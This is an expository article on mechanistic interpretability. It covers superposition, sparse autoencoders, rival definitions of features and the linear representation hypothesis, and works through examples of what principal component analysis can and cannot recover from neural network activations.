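# Whether Neural Networks Learn Discrete Features, and What Clustering and Principal Component Analysis Can Recover

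## Activations, directions and the tools for reading them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. Engineers design this procedure, but they do not specify what the network learns. Researchers can inspect the intermediate results of the calculation, called activations, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour from them.

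Much of that field works from the hypothesis that each activation is a mixture of separate learned features. A feature is a proposed unit of what the network represents, such as that a passage is in Arabic or that a word belongs to a citation. It is an open question whether trained networks contain separate features or whether the tools researchers use to look for them impose the separation. Another is whether simple statistics can find them.

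### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation vector. If the list has d numbers, the vector is a point in d-dimensional space, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. Text enters a language model as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and each token has its own activation vector at every layer.

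Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer these vectors accumulate. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out the description that later work relies on. A token starts as an embedding, a fixed vector for that token. Each layer then has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token by itself. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back, so that after any given layer

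vector = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far.

This running sum is called the residual stream. Layers "read" from it by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding their output to it. It has from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

The individual coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, because rotating the whole space, and the matrices that read from and write to it to match, would not change the model's behaviour (ignoring a normalisation step that most analyses fold into the matrices). The coordinates inside an MLP are not arbitrary, because each number passes separately through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In this literature, "neuron" usually means one of these MLP coordinates.

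The residual stream has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that write to it. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results.

### From a table of numbers to directions

A researcher can run a model over a body of text, record the vector at one layer for every token, and stack these vectors into a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used 8 billion rows of 512 columns, all from a one-layer transformer. Principal component analysis and clustering use only such a table, which does not record what the rest of the network does with each row.

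The statistics that describe an activation matrix are easiest to picture when it has two columns, because each row is then a dot on graph paper. The four dots (1, 2), (3, 2), (5, 6) and (7, 6) have mean (4, 4), the centre of the cloud. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean along a given line. Here it is 5 horizontally and 4 vertically, for a total of 9. Covariance measures whether the two coordinates rise and fall together. It is calculated by multiplying each dot's horizontal offset from the mean by its vertical offset and averaging the products. The products here are 6, 2, 2 and 6, so the covariance is 4, and its positive sign means that the cloud slopes upward to the right.

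A direction is a line through the space, given by a vector of length 1, and it need not follow either axis. The rising diagonal is the direction (0.71, 0.71). If we drop each dot perpendicularly onto that diagonal, the variance along it is 8.5 out of a total of 9. The variance along the direction at right angles to it is only 0.5. So the dots vary mostly along a direction that combines both columns. The same can happen with thousands of columns, when there are too many to plot on a graph.

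Directions matter here because of the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions (all features in its strong form, many in its weak form). Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *From superposition to sparse codes* by giving a vision transformer one picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both together. The sum of the activation vectors for the elephant and the ball came close to the vector for the combined picture. Photographs of a dog and a cat behaved the same way, and over ten further examples the match was better than chance for activations but not for raw pixels. If features add up like this, it may be possible to separate the sum back into individual features.

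### Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Looking for features in individual neurons works in some vision models. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, a number of neurons respond to curves. This approach mostly fails in language models. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite at right angles. Each neuron then responds slightly to many features.

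*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a network would do this, using small networks whose features were known in advance. Each entry of an artificial input x stood for one feature, which was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network mapped the n features to a smaller number of dimensions, m, by computing h = Wx, and then computed a reconstruction of the input, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Training penalised the squared error between x and x′, with more weight on the more important features.

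Without the ReLU, the network behaves much like principal component analysis, keeping the m most important features and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, it does the same as long as the features are active most of the time. Once the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually zero, the network begins to represent more than m of them.

The smallest case, two features A and B in a single dimension, shows why this helps. The network can store A as a positive number and B as a negative one. If A alone is active at 0.8, the stored number is 0.8, and the ReLU correctly returns 0.8 for A and 0 for B. If both are active at 0.8, they cancel, and the network loses both. But if each is independently active on 5 percent of inputs, exactly one is active on 9.5 percent of inputs and both on only 0.25 percent, so collisions cause little error overall.

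Five equally important sparse features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. With arrows of length 1, a feature active at full strength also produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and −0.81 on each of the two features further round. The ReLU removes the negative readings, and a slight negative bias reduces the positive ones. Superposition causes these false readings, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. They also showed that a network can calculate with features in superposition. When they trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs, the networks used superposition if the inputs were sparse enough.

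It is still unclear how far this carries over to large models. The toy-model paper says the neat geometry is probably due in part to the simplicity of the toy model, and a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that superposition is present, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in that case and must guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore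 favours the neuron with two meanings. No method could separate A from B using that neuron's output, whereas sparse features in superposition are in principle recoverable.

### Sparse autoencoders and how to score them

Undoing superposition means finding more directions than there are dimensions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that researchers train on the table of activations. It has a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, typically several times as many as the activation has coordinates, though Bricken and colleagues went up to 131,072 entries for 512 neurons. For an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for each entry, zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ), and the decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, which pushes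 most of them to exactly zero. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths, with k often between 32 and 150. The number of non-zero strengths for one activation is its L0. Sparsity makes the problem solvable, because an oversized dictionary can otherwise produce the same vector in infinitely many ways. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast SAEs with older autoencoders, which, like principal component analysis, describe every input with the same few numbers. An SAE has many more numbers available but uses only a few for each input.

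Comparing an SAE with anything simpler requires a score for how well the rebuilt activations match the originals. The usual one is explained variance, here in the form that *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives:

explained variance = 1 − (Σ ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖²) / (Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²)

The numerator is the sum of the squared errors over all rows, and the denominator is the sum of the squared distances from the mean x̄. Suppose a method rebuilds two of the four dots, (1, 2) and (3, 2), as (2, 2), and the other two as (6, 6). Every dot is off by 1, so the squared errors total 4. The squared distances from the mean total 36, so the score is 1 − 4/36, or about 0.89.

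Subtracting the mean prevents a method from scoring well just by returning the same point every time. A method that returns (4, 4) for every dot correctly scores 0. If the sum in the denominator measured distances from the origin instead, it would be 164, and the same method would score 0.78. Definitions also vary between papers. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the variance of the error as the numerator, so an error that is the same for every point does not lower the score.

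Even a correct score near 1 can mislead. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which extremely large activation values put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along a single direction. A dictionary that reconstructs that direction well scores close to 1 even if it reconstructs the others poorly. Delisle and Tan found that a dictionary can score 99.96 percent and still leave 33 percent of the variance in the remaining directions unexplained.

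### Probing, steering and ablation

Explained variance does not show whether the network uses a direction, so researchers use other procedures to investigate that. Probing means training a simple classifier to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. Success shows that the information is present, though later layers may not use it. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activation while the network runs and observing how the output changes. A common choice of direction is the mean activation on one kind of prompt minus the mean on another. Ablation means setting a component to zero or to its average value and measuring how much the network's performance drops.

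Steering and ablation give causal evidence, which a probe alone does not, but Barez and colleagues list several ways the results can mislead. A steering vector may disturb many features at once, and removing information may have no effect because the network stores another copy elsewhere.

### What a complete list would be good for

Someone who wants to detect a known concept, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, hardly needs a theory of features. Peng and colleagues review an evaluation on 113 such detection tasks, in which classifiers trained on SAE feature strengths did no better than classifiers trained on the raw activations. They argue that SAEs are most useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. An SAE's dictionary offers candidate concepts without the labelled examples that a classifier needs.

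In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use. They argued that if researchers could enumerate every feature in a model, they could make claims about all of them at once, for instance that no feature to do with deception takes part in a given computation. Such a claim would cover problems that nobody had thought to test for, but it would be reliable only if the list of features were complete. If activations do not consist of separate features, no complete list exists, and a dictionary is at best what Bricken and colleagues, who took no side on the question, called "a convenient post-hoc description". If separate features do exist but account for little of the variance, a method that ranks directions by variance could produce a list that looks complete but omits them.

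## What it would mean for a network to have discrete features

Whether a complete list of a network's features could exist depends on what "feature", "discrete" and "learned" mean. Researchers use "feature" for several different things, and "discrete" and "learned" each cover three separate claims.

### Rival definitions of a feature

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that the word "feature" is ambiguous, which causes part of the confusion. It sometimes refers to a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment, and sometimes to the part of the network that represents the property, such as a neuron or a direction.

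In the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues used a working definition of a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular, and it is hard to apply to a particular model because the sufficiently large network is usually hypothetical. They also considered two simpler definitions. Limiting features to properties that humans can understand is too narrow, because AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on some important chemical structure that no chemist yet understands, and that should still count. If every function of the input were a feature, "cat plus car" would be as good a feature as "cat", so that definition is too broad.

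The most common definition of a feature inside a network is a direction in activation space that has a function in the computation, so that changing the activation along it changes the output in a specific way. Barez and colleagues define a feature more broadly, as any geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. They warn that finding one such structure does not rule out others. For example, a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only part of how the model represents refusal.

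Some papers use "feature" even more narrowly. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses it to mean a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). By that definition, training an SAE always produces features, so their existence cannot show that the network had them before the SAE was trained.

### Regions instead of directions

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, proposed regions of activation space as the basic unit. The points where the input to a neuron's ReLU is zero form a flat boundary between the region where the neuron is on and the region where it is off. Two neurons whose boundaries cross divide a plane into four cells. Thousands of neurons over several layers divide activation space into an enormous number of cells, called polytopes.

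Within one polytope no neuron switches on or off, so all the layers together act like a single matrix multiplication plus a constant. Each polytope has a label, called its spline code, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Crossing a boundary flips one digit of the code and usually changes the calculation only slightly. Black and colleagues therefore suggested that a feature might be a group of nearby polytopes that transform activations in similar ways.

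Black and colleagues were responding to a weakness in the idea of features as directions. When they scaled up an image classifier's activation for a picture of a cougar, the network classified the picture as a cheetah. If directions carried all the meaning, a longer activation would have made the concept more intense without turning it into another concept. A direction seems to keep its meaning only over some range of lengths, and the researchers hoped polytope boundaries would mark that range.

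The experiments partly supported this. Boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, though the difference was small and was absent in an untrained network. But the predicted class also changed at large activation lengths, where boundaries were sparse, which the theory had not predicted. Directions also kept their meaning more consistently than a strict polytope view would suggest. Most of the directions that Black and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 small, an early language model, had a single meaning across many polytopes.

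They were unsure whether the approach was worth using. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and so far the method has not split activations into parts that people can understand independently.

### Three senses of "discrete"

A network's features can be called discrete in three senses, each of which can hold without the others: there is a definite number of features, each feature is either on or off, or activations form clusters separated by empty space.

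A network can have a definite number of features even if each one varies by degree. In the toy models of superposition, an active feature could take any value between 0 and 1. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) give a more natural example in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained a small network to judge where one American city lies relative to another, for instance that Seattle is north-west of Denver. A linear probe could then recover each city's coordinates from its vector, even for cities not used to train the probe. So this network has two features, east-west and north-south position. Both are graded, and together they spread the cities over a map instead of sorting them into isolated groups. Prieto and colleagues call these value-coding features, in contrast to presence-coding features, which are yes-or-no properties such as whether a token is the word "cat".

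There need not be a definite number of on-off features. "Warmer than 20 degrees" is either true or false, and so is "warmer than 20.1 degrees". The threshold can go anywhere, so there is no fixed list of such features. On-off features also need not produce isolated groups. A hundred independent on-off features have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10³⁰. If a network packed them into ten dimensions, a sample of its activations would look like one continuous cloud.

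Activations can also form isolated points without on-off features. A network that adds numbers on a clock face with 59 positions has only 59 possible inputs in each slot, each with its own fixed vector, so there are 59 separate points. But the network calculates with sines and cosines, which take many intermediate values, as described at the end of this section. Isolated groups also don't determine the number of features, because groups can nest. Greyhounds and poodles might form separate clusters inside a larger cluster of dogs, with clear gaps at both levels.

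These differences affect the choice of method. A complete catalogue requires a definite number of features but not gaps between activations, whereas clustering has an obvious target only if there are gaps.

### Three senses of "learned"

A feature may count as learned because it was absent before training, because the network uses it, or because it reappears when researchers repeat the training.

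Testing whether features were absent before training requires comparing the trained network with an untrained one, as Black and colleagues did. A network with random weights already gives different words different vectors, so some structure in the activations may not come from training.

Showing that a network uses a representation requires an intervention as well as a probe, so *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates how a representation forms from whether the network uses it. Prieto and colleagues tested both in their city network. When they kept the two coordinates and replaced everything else, more than 90 percent of the dimensions, with its average, accuracy fell only from 98 to 93 percent. When they removed just the coordinates, accuracy fell to 22 percent, roughly what guessing among four quadrants would give.

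The word "reliably" makes recurrence across networks part of the toy-model definition. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak form of universality, in which separately trained networks learn the same algorithms, from a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. They find more support for the weak form. Evidence for the strong form comes mostly from similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

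The answer can also depend on how abstractly we describe the network. Small transformers trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, learn either of two algorithms, called "clock" and "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out the same more abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

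A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a network might learn a representation that its later layers don't use, or it might depend on a feature that doesn't appear in other training runs.

### The weak and strong linear representation hypotheses

*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Lewis Smith, 2024) is the most detailed critique of the idea that networks consist of features. Smith worked on language model interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. It first distinguishes the weak linear representation hypothesis, that some or many features are directions, from the strong one, that all or the vast majority are. Smith thought the weak form was well supported but the strong form was speculative, because finding many linear features is little evidence about whether the rest are linear.

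Lee and colleagues are more critical of the weak form because it is very hard to refute. A defender shown a nonlinear feature can always reply that the hypothesis covers only some features. Most authors who use the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" mean something like this weak form. The phrase had appeared in five papers by 2022 and in 612 by December 2025.

The strong form is easier to refute, and researchers have published counterexamples. Some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric shells, and some language models place the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong form is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though its version also requires the directions to be universal and disentangled.

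To make the hypothesis testable, Lee and colleagues propose stating it for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset at a time. Let h(x) be the activation for input x, and let y(x) be the true value of the feature. The feature is linearly represented if there is a matrix W and a vector b such that

average over the dataset of loss(W h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε,

where the loss measures the prediction error and ε is a tolerance chosen in advance.

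The choice of feature can determine whether a linear probe succeeds. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were right only 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99 percent. The researchers could easily have concluded from the black-and-white probes alone that the network did not represent the board linearly.

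### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith argues that much work with SAEs relies on a second assumption, monosemanticity. This is the idea that each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand without looking at the rest of the network.

Together, the strong linear hypothesis and monosemanticity imply what Smith calls the strong feature hypothesis, that a long enough catalogue of features completely describes the model. Under the linear hypothesis, the network uses only, or almost only, directions, and monosemanticity means that a label for each direction captures what it does. Either premise could be true without the other. A network might compute entirely with directions that nobody can interpret, or it might store simple concepts in some nonlinear form.

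Smith did not know how many researchers would defend the whole hypothesis if asked, but thought that common practices assume it. One such practice is judging an SAE by how many of its features have an obvious meaning in the text that activates them most. Another is the plan, described in the previous section, to make a model safe by checking every feature in it.

The essay tests the hypothesis on several hard cases, including the concept of a dog. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a combination of all the breeds, and it is unclear whether a network should have separate directions for "dog" and "greyhound" or treat one as a variation of the other. Smith doubts that the world divides naturally into simple concepts. A defender could answer that the network's computation determines which directions it uses, whatever the English words are. The defender could then still claim that directions have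 a function, but could no longer assume that each one matches a simple concept.

Another case is a loop counter. Many computer programs repeat a step and count the repetitions. The count has an exact role in the program, but it need not correspond to anything in the input or output. If a network kept such a count along a direction, that would fit the strong linear hypothesis. But without understanding the procedure, someone who looked only at the text that activated the direction would probably see no pattern. Smith offers this as a possibility and does not report finding such a counter in a language model.

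A dictionary can reconstruct activations more accurately without giving a better account of the network. Given a million activations, a dictionary with a million entries can store a copy of each one. It then rebuilds every activation perfectly from a single entry, so its explained variance is 1 and its L0 is 1, but it contains no general concepts. Smith compares it to Funes, a character in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, who remembers everything and gives every number its own name but cannot think in abstractions. A much smaller dictionary could begin to have the same problem if it had separate entries for combinations of properties.

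The chess case challenges the linear hypothesis itself. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep gave better results after A. The program represents the choice but may not represent the reasons anywhere. Smith calls this tacit representation, a term borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has tacit knowledge if it behaves as though it knows something without storing that knowledge as a separate item.

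Dennett argues that some knowledge must be tacit. If a chess player could apply the rule for moving a knight only by consulting an internal statement of it, the player would also need to know how to apply that statement. If this took another statement, the process would never end, so at some point the system has to act without consulting one. If goals can be tacit too, a model could pursue one without having any feature for it. Smith notes that many animals behave in ways that spread their genes without representing that goal anywhere.

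The chess example shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but not how common it is in language models. AlphaZero's search is ordinary program code that runs outside the neural network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights.

### The case for features, and the replies

The best evidence for features is that researchers have found directions for so many concepts. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places, among others. In the best-known case, researchers at Anthropic increased the strength of a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. This would be hard to explain if the feature's direction played no part in the model's computation.

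There is also a theoretical reason to expect networks to store features as directions. Each neuron first takes a weighted sum of its inputs, and in this one step it can pick out a feature that an earlier layer stored as a direction. Reading a nonlinear code would take further layers. Elhage and colleagues concluded that nonlinear codes are generally inefficient for neural networks.

The efficiency argument, however, supports only codes that a neuron can read directly. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish storing features linearly from reading them linearly. An activation can be a sum of feature directions even if no weighted sum of its coordinates recovers the individual features accurately. If at most k of m possible features are active at once, classical results show that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough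 to store them, provided that the decoder can be nonlinear.

Smith's main reply is that success with linear features may have made them look more typical than they are, since the popular methods look for directions. A list of active features may also leave out structure. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) observes that most computer programs use data structures more complex than a set of items. For instance, the features "dog", "man" and "bite" are not enough to determine who bit whom.

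Defenders of the linear hypothesis can often keep it by choosing different features. For example, a circle of weekdays can be described with two directions, one for the sine of each day's angle and one for the cosine. Elhage and colleagues accept that nonlinear codes can count as linear ones "with more exotic features". But the sine and cosine features are not monosemantic, because the sine of Tuesday's angle means very little without the cosine.

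In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have been more confident and that its title should have called the strong feature hypothesis wrong. Smith now thinks the regress argument probably always refuted versions of the hypothesis that include monosemanticity. Smith found it more defensible to claim only that networks compute mainly with directions, whatever those directions mean, but remained sceptical of that claim too. Smith still recommends SAEs for exploring a model, but not for finding its true variables.

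### Features and the steps of a computation

Even when researchers have identified the right features, they may not know how the network computes with them. Modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic mentioned above, is an example. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers trained to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59, so 50 and 20 give 11.

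Their models used the pizza algorithm. The network places each number a on a circle, at the point (cos ka, sin ka), so that counting past 58 leads back to 0. It does this for a handful of frequencies k. The network then averages the points for a and b. The average lies on the line through the circle's centre at angle k(a + b)/2, which is half the angle needed for the sum, and it is closer to the centre the further apart the two points are. The MLP then doubles the angle. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score of

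|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct answer. For some pairs a and b, the factor in front is close to zero, and the model compensates with extra frequencies twice as high as the main ones.

Earlier researchers had already found these sines and cosines. They had also confirmed that the MLP doubles the angle, by running every pair of numbers through it, but they could not explain how it did so. Yip and colleagues found that nearly every neuron works mainly with one frequency and has its own offset φ on the circle. The weights on its output follow an offset of 2φ. Adding up the neurons approximates an integral over all possible offsets:

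∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π.

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to the area under this curve. Yip and colleagues confirmed the result in another 150 transformers.

The sines and cosines are features by almost any definition, and the network uses them. But a list of them would not explain how the MLP works, and an individual neuron's rectangle is meaningful only as part of the sum.

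The same network also has more than one accurate description. A table of all 3,481 pairs of inputs, with a separate "feature" for each pair, would predict its answers just as well as the trigonometry. Such a table can be useful for testing the network case by case, but it would not help anyone work out how deleting half the neurons would change the answers.

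## What principal component analysis finds in activations

The sines and cosines of modular addition are easy to recognise because the task has a known mathematical structure. Researchers rarely have a known structure to look for in a language model. Without one, the simplest way to start is principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method dating from 1901 that finds the directions along which the activations vary most.

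### The algorithm

PCA works on a table of activations with n rows, one per token, and d columns.

1. Centre the data by subtracting each column's mean, which moves the middle of the cloud to the origin. Call the centred table X.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = XᵀX/n. It has d rows and d columns, with the variance of each column on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of columns elsewhere.
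3. Find the eigenvectors of C. These are the directions v that C stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv. The number λ is the eigenvalue.
4. Rank the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first. These are the principal components.
5. Keep the first k, and describe each activation by its k coordinates along them.

An eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The variance along any direction w of length 1 is wᵀCw, which equals λ when Cw = λw. Any other direction is a mixture of eigenvectors, so its variance is a weighted average of their eigenvalues and cannot exceed the largest. The first component is therefore the direction of greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) pictures the covariance matrix as an ellipsoid with the first component as its longest axis. The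 explained variance of the first k components is the sum of their eigenvalues divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

The four dots from the first section have the covariance matrix [[5, 4], [4, 4]], with eigenvalues of about 8.53 and 0.47. The first component is (0.75, 0.66), slightly flatter than the diagonal, and it explains 95 percent of the variance.

Software often skips the covariance matrix and computes the singular value decomposition of the centred table, X = USVᵀ. The columns of U and V are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and S is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers called singular values. Substituting this into the covariance matrix XᵀX/n gives V(S²/n)Vᵀ. So the columns of V are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is a squared singular value divided by n. Each row of US contains one activation's coordinates along the components.

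### Two features that match neither component

Suppose a two-dimensional layer stores two features. The first has strength a and direction (1, 0), and the second has strength b and direction (0.6, 0.8), so the angle between them is about 53 degrees. Both strengths have variance 1, and they are independent. Each feature contributes its own matrix to the covariance, and the two add up:

[[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]] = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]].

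The eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. The first component is (0.89, 0.45), which lies midway between the two features and explains 80 percent of the variance. The second is (−0.45, 0.89). Ignoring the mean, an activation's coordinate is 0.89(a + b) along the first component and 0.45(b − a) along the second, so PCA returns the sum and the difference of the features, each scaled by a constant. If a stood for Arabic text and b for citations, the texts that score highest on the first component would tend to be Arabic passages full of citations, and a researcher might conclude that the network had a feature for that combination.

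Increasing one feature's variance helps principal component analysis recover only that feature's direction. If a has variance 4 and b still has variance 1, the first component moves to within about 7 degrees of a's direction. The second component must be perpendicular to the first, so it is 44 degrees from b's direction.

The components are perpendicular because they are eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C, which is symmetric. If two eigenvectors v and w have different eigenvalues λ and μ, symmetry makes wᵀCv equal to both λ(w · v) and μ(w · v), so w · v must be zero. Two components therefore cannot both match features that are not at right angles, whatever the variances.

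### Three features in a plane

If three independent features of variance 1 lie in the same plane, 120 degrees apart, along (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), their contributions to the covariance matrix add up to [[1.5, 0], [0, 1.5]]. The variance is 1.5 in every direction, so the eigenvalues are equal, and any two perpendicular directions are equally good components. With a real sample, the pair the software returns depends on random variation in the data, so another sample would give a different pair.

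Even without the tie, PCA could not have given each of the three features its own component, because a plane has at most two perpendicular directions. In d dimensions, there are at most d components. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, as under the superposition hypothesis, PCA cannot give each feature its own component.

The covariance matrix does not determine how many features there are. The five features of the toy-model pentagon, if they are independent and equally strong, produce the same variance in every direction, and so do two such features that are perpendicular. PCA therefore receives the same input in both cases, apart from the overall scale.

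Nearly equal eigenvalues cause almost as much trouble as equal ones, because a component's direction becomes less stable as the gap between its eigenvalue and the neighbouring ones shrinks. Suppose the variances along two axes are 1.51 and 1.50, with no covariance, so that the first component is the horizontal axis. If a new sample shifts the covariance to 0.02, the first component turns by 38 degrees. If the variances were 2.50 and 1.50, the same shift would turn it by about 1 degree.

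A component's sign is also arbitrary, because if v satisfies Cv = λv, so does −v. For example, PCA can find a line that runs from formal to informal text, but the software may label either end as positive. For a feature that is either absent or present in some positive amount, only one sign is right, and someone has to look at examples to find out which.

### When the components are the features

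PCA can recover features, but their directions must be at right angles, which means there can be no more features than dimensions, and their strengths must be uncorrelated and have clearly different variances. For example, if two uncorrelated features lie along (1, 0) with variance 2 and (0, 1) with variance 1, the covariance matrix is [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and the principal components lie along the feature directions. Having few features helps, because a long list of eigenvalues is likely to contain some that are nearly equal.

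Principal component analysis mixes perpendicular features when they are correlated. If two such features each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.5, the components lie along the two diagonals and represent the features' sum and difference. Features of text often occur together, as source code and indentation do, so the components may not match individual features even when those features are perpendicular.

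A further step, whitening, removes the requirement that the directions be perpendicular. It divides each activation's coordinate along a component by the square root of that component's eigenvalue, so that every direction has variance 1. In the two-feature example, whitening moves the features to (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), which are at right angles. Running PCA again cannot find them, because the variance is now the same in every direction. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds them by using more than the covariance. It looks for directions along which the values depart most from a bell curve, as the strengths of sparse features do.

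In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared PCA and ICA on a problem with a known answer. They built a layer of 28 artificial edge detectors that differed in angle, frequency (how closely spaced the stripes were) and phase (which side of the edge was dark). PCA found frequency and phase but missed angle, whether they kept three components or six. ICA found all three. Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA missed angle because its components have to be perpendicular. In the first layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, PCA found five of the seven properties they expected from earlier work, and ICA found all seven. In both tests, a person had to decide what each component meant by looking at generated images.

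Whitening can also help SAEs. In a two-dimensional simulation, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, showed that the sparsest description of correlated data need not use the true features, but that it did after whitening. They then trained SAEs on two language models with and without whitening. For ReLU SAEs, whitening raised accuracy from 75.7 to 81.2 percent for classifiers that use a single dictionary entry, but lowered explained variance from 0.81 to 0.77. The changes were similar for TopK SAEs. Explained variance may fall because whitening treats all directions equally, and some of them may contain only noise.

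### PCA on ordinary text

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers judge PCA by whether its components are interpretable and useful. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses an automatic test of interpretability. GPT-4 reads passages on which a direction is strongly active and describes what they have in common. GPT-3.5 then uses that description to predict how active the direction will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

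In the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model, SAE features scored higher than principal components, ICA components, individual coordinates and random directions. The advantage was large in the early layers and had almost disappeared by the last one.

Earlier work in the same project, also in 2023, measured how interpretability changes down PCA's ranking. In an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons, roughly the first 30 components tended to be highly interpretable. Later components scored no better than individual neurons, which are mostly polysemantic. The team scored only 40 to 150 directions per method, choosing the highest-variance components for PCA, so more than 1,800 components went untested. One would expect this pattern if the layer had a few strong, well-separated directions and many weaker features that PCA mixes together, but this experiment cannot confirm that explanation.

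Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the directions could isolate a particular behaviour. They gave Pythia-410M sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They then ran the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and copied feature strengths from the second run into the first to bring the model's predictions closer to those for the second sentence. For the same closeness of match, copying SAE features took fewer and smaller changes than copying principal components. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage. However, the sparser dictionaries could not match the target as closely, even when the researchers copied many features, because an SAE loses part of every activation, while a full set of principal components preserves all of it.

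### A benchmark for detecting and steering concepts

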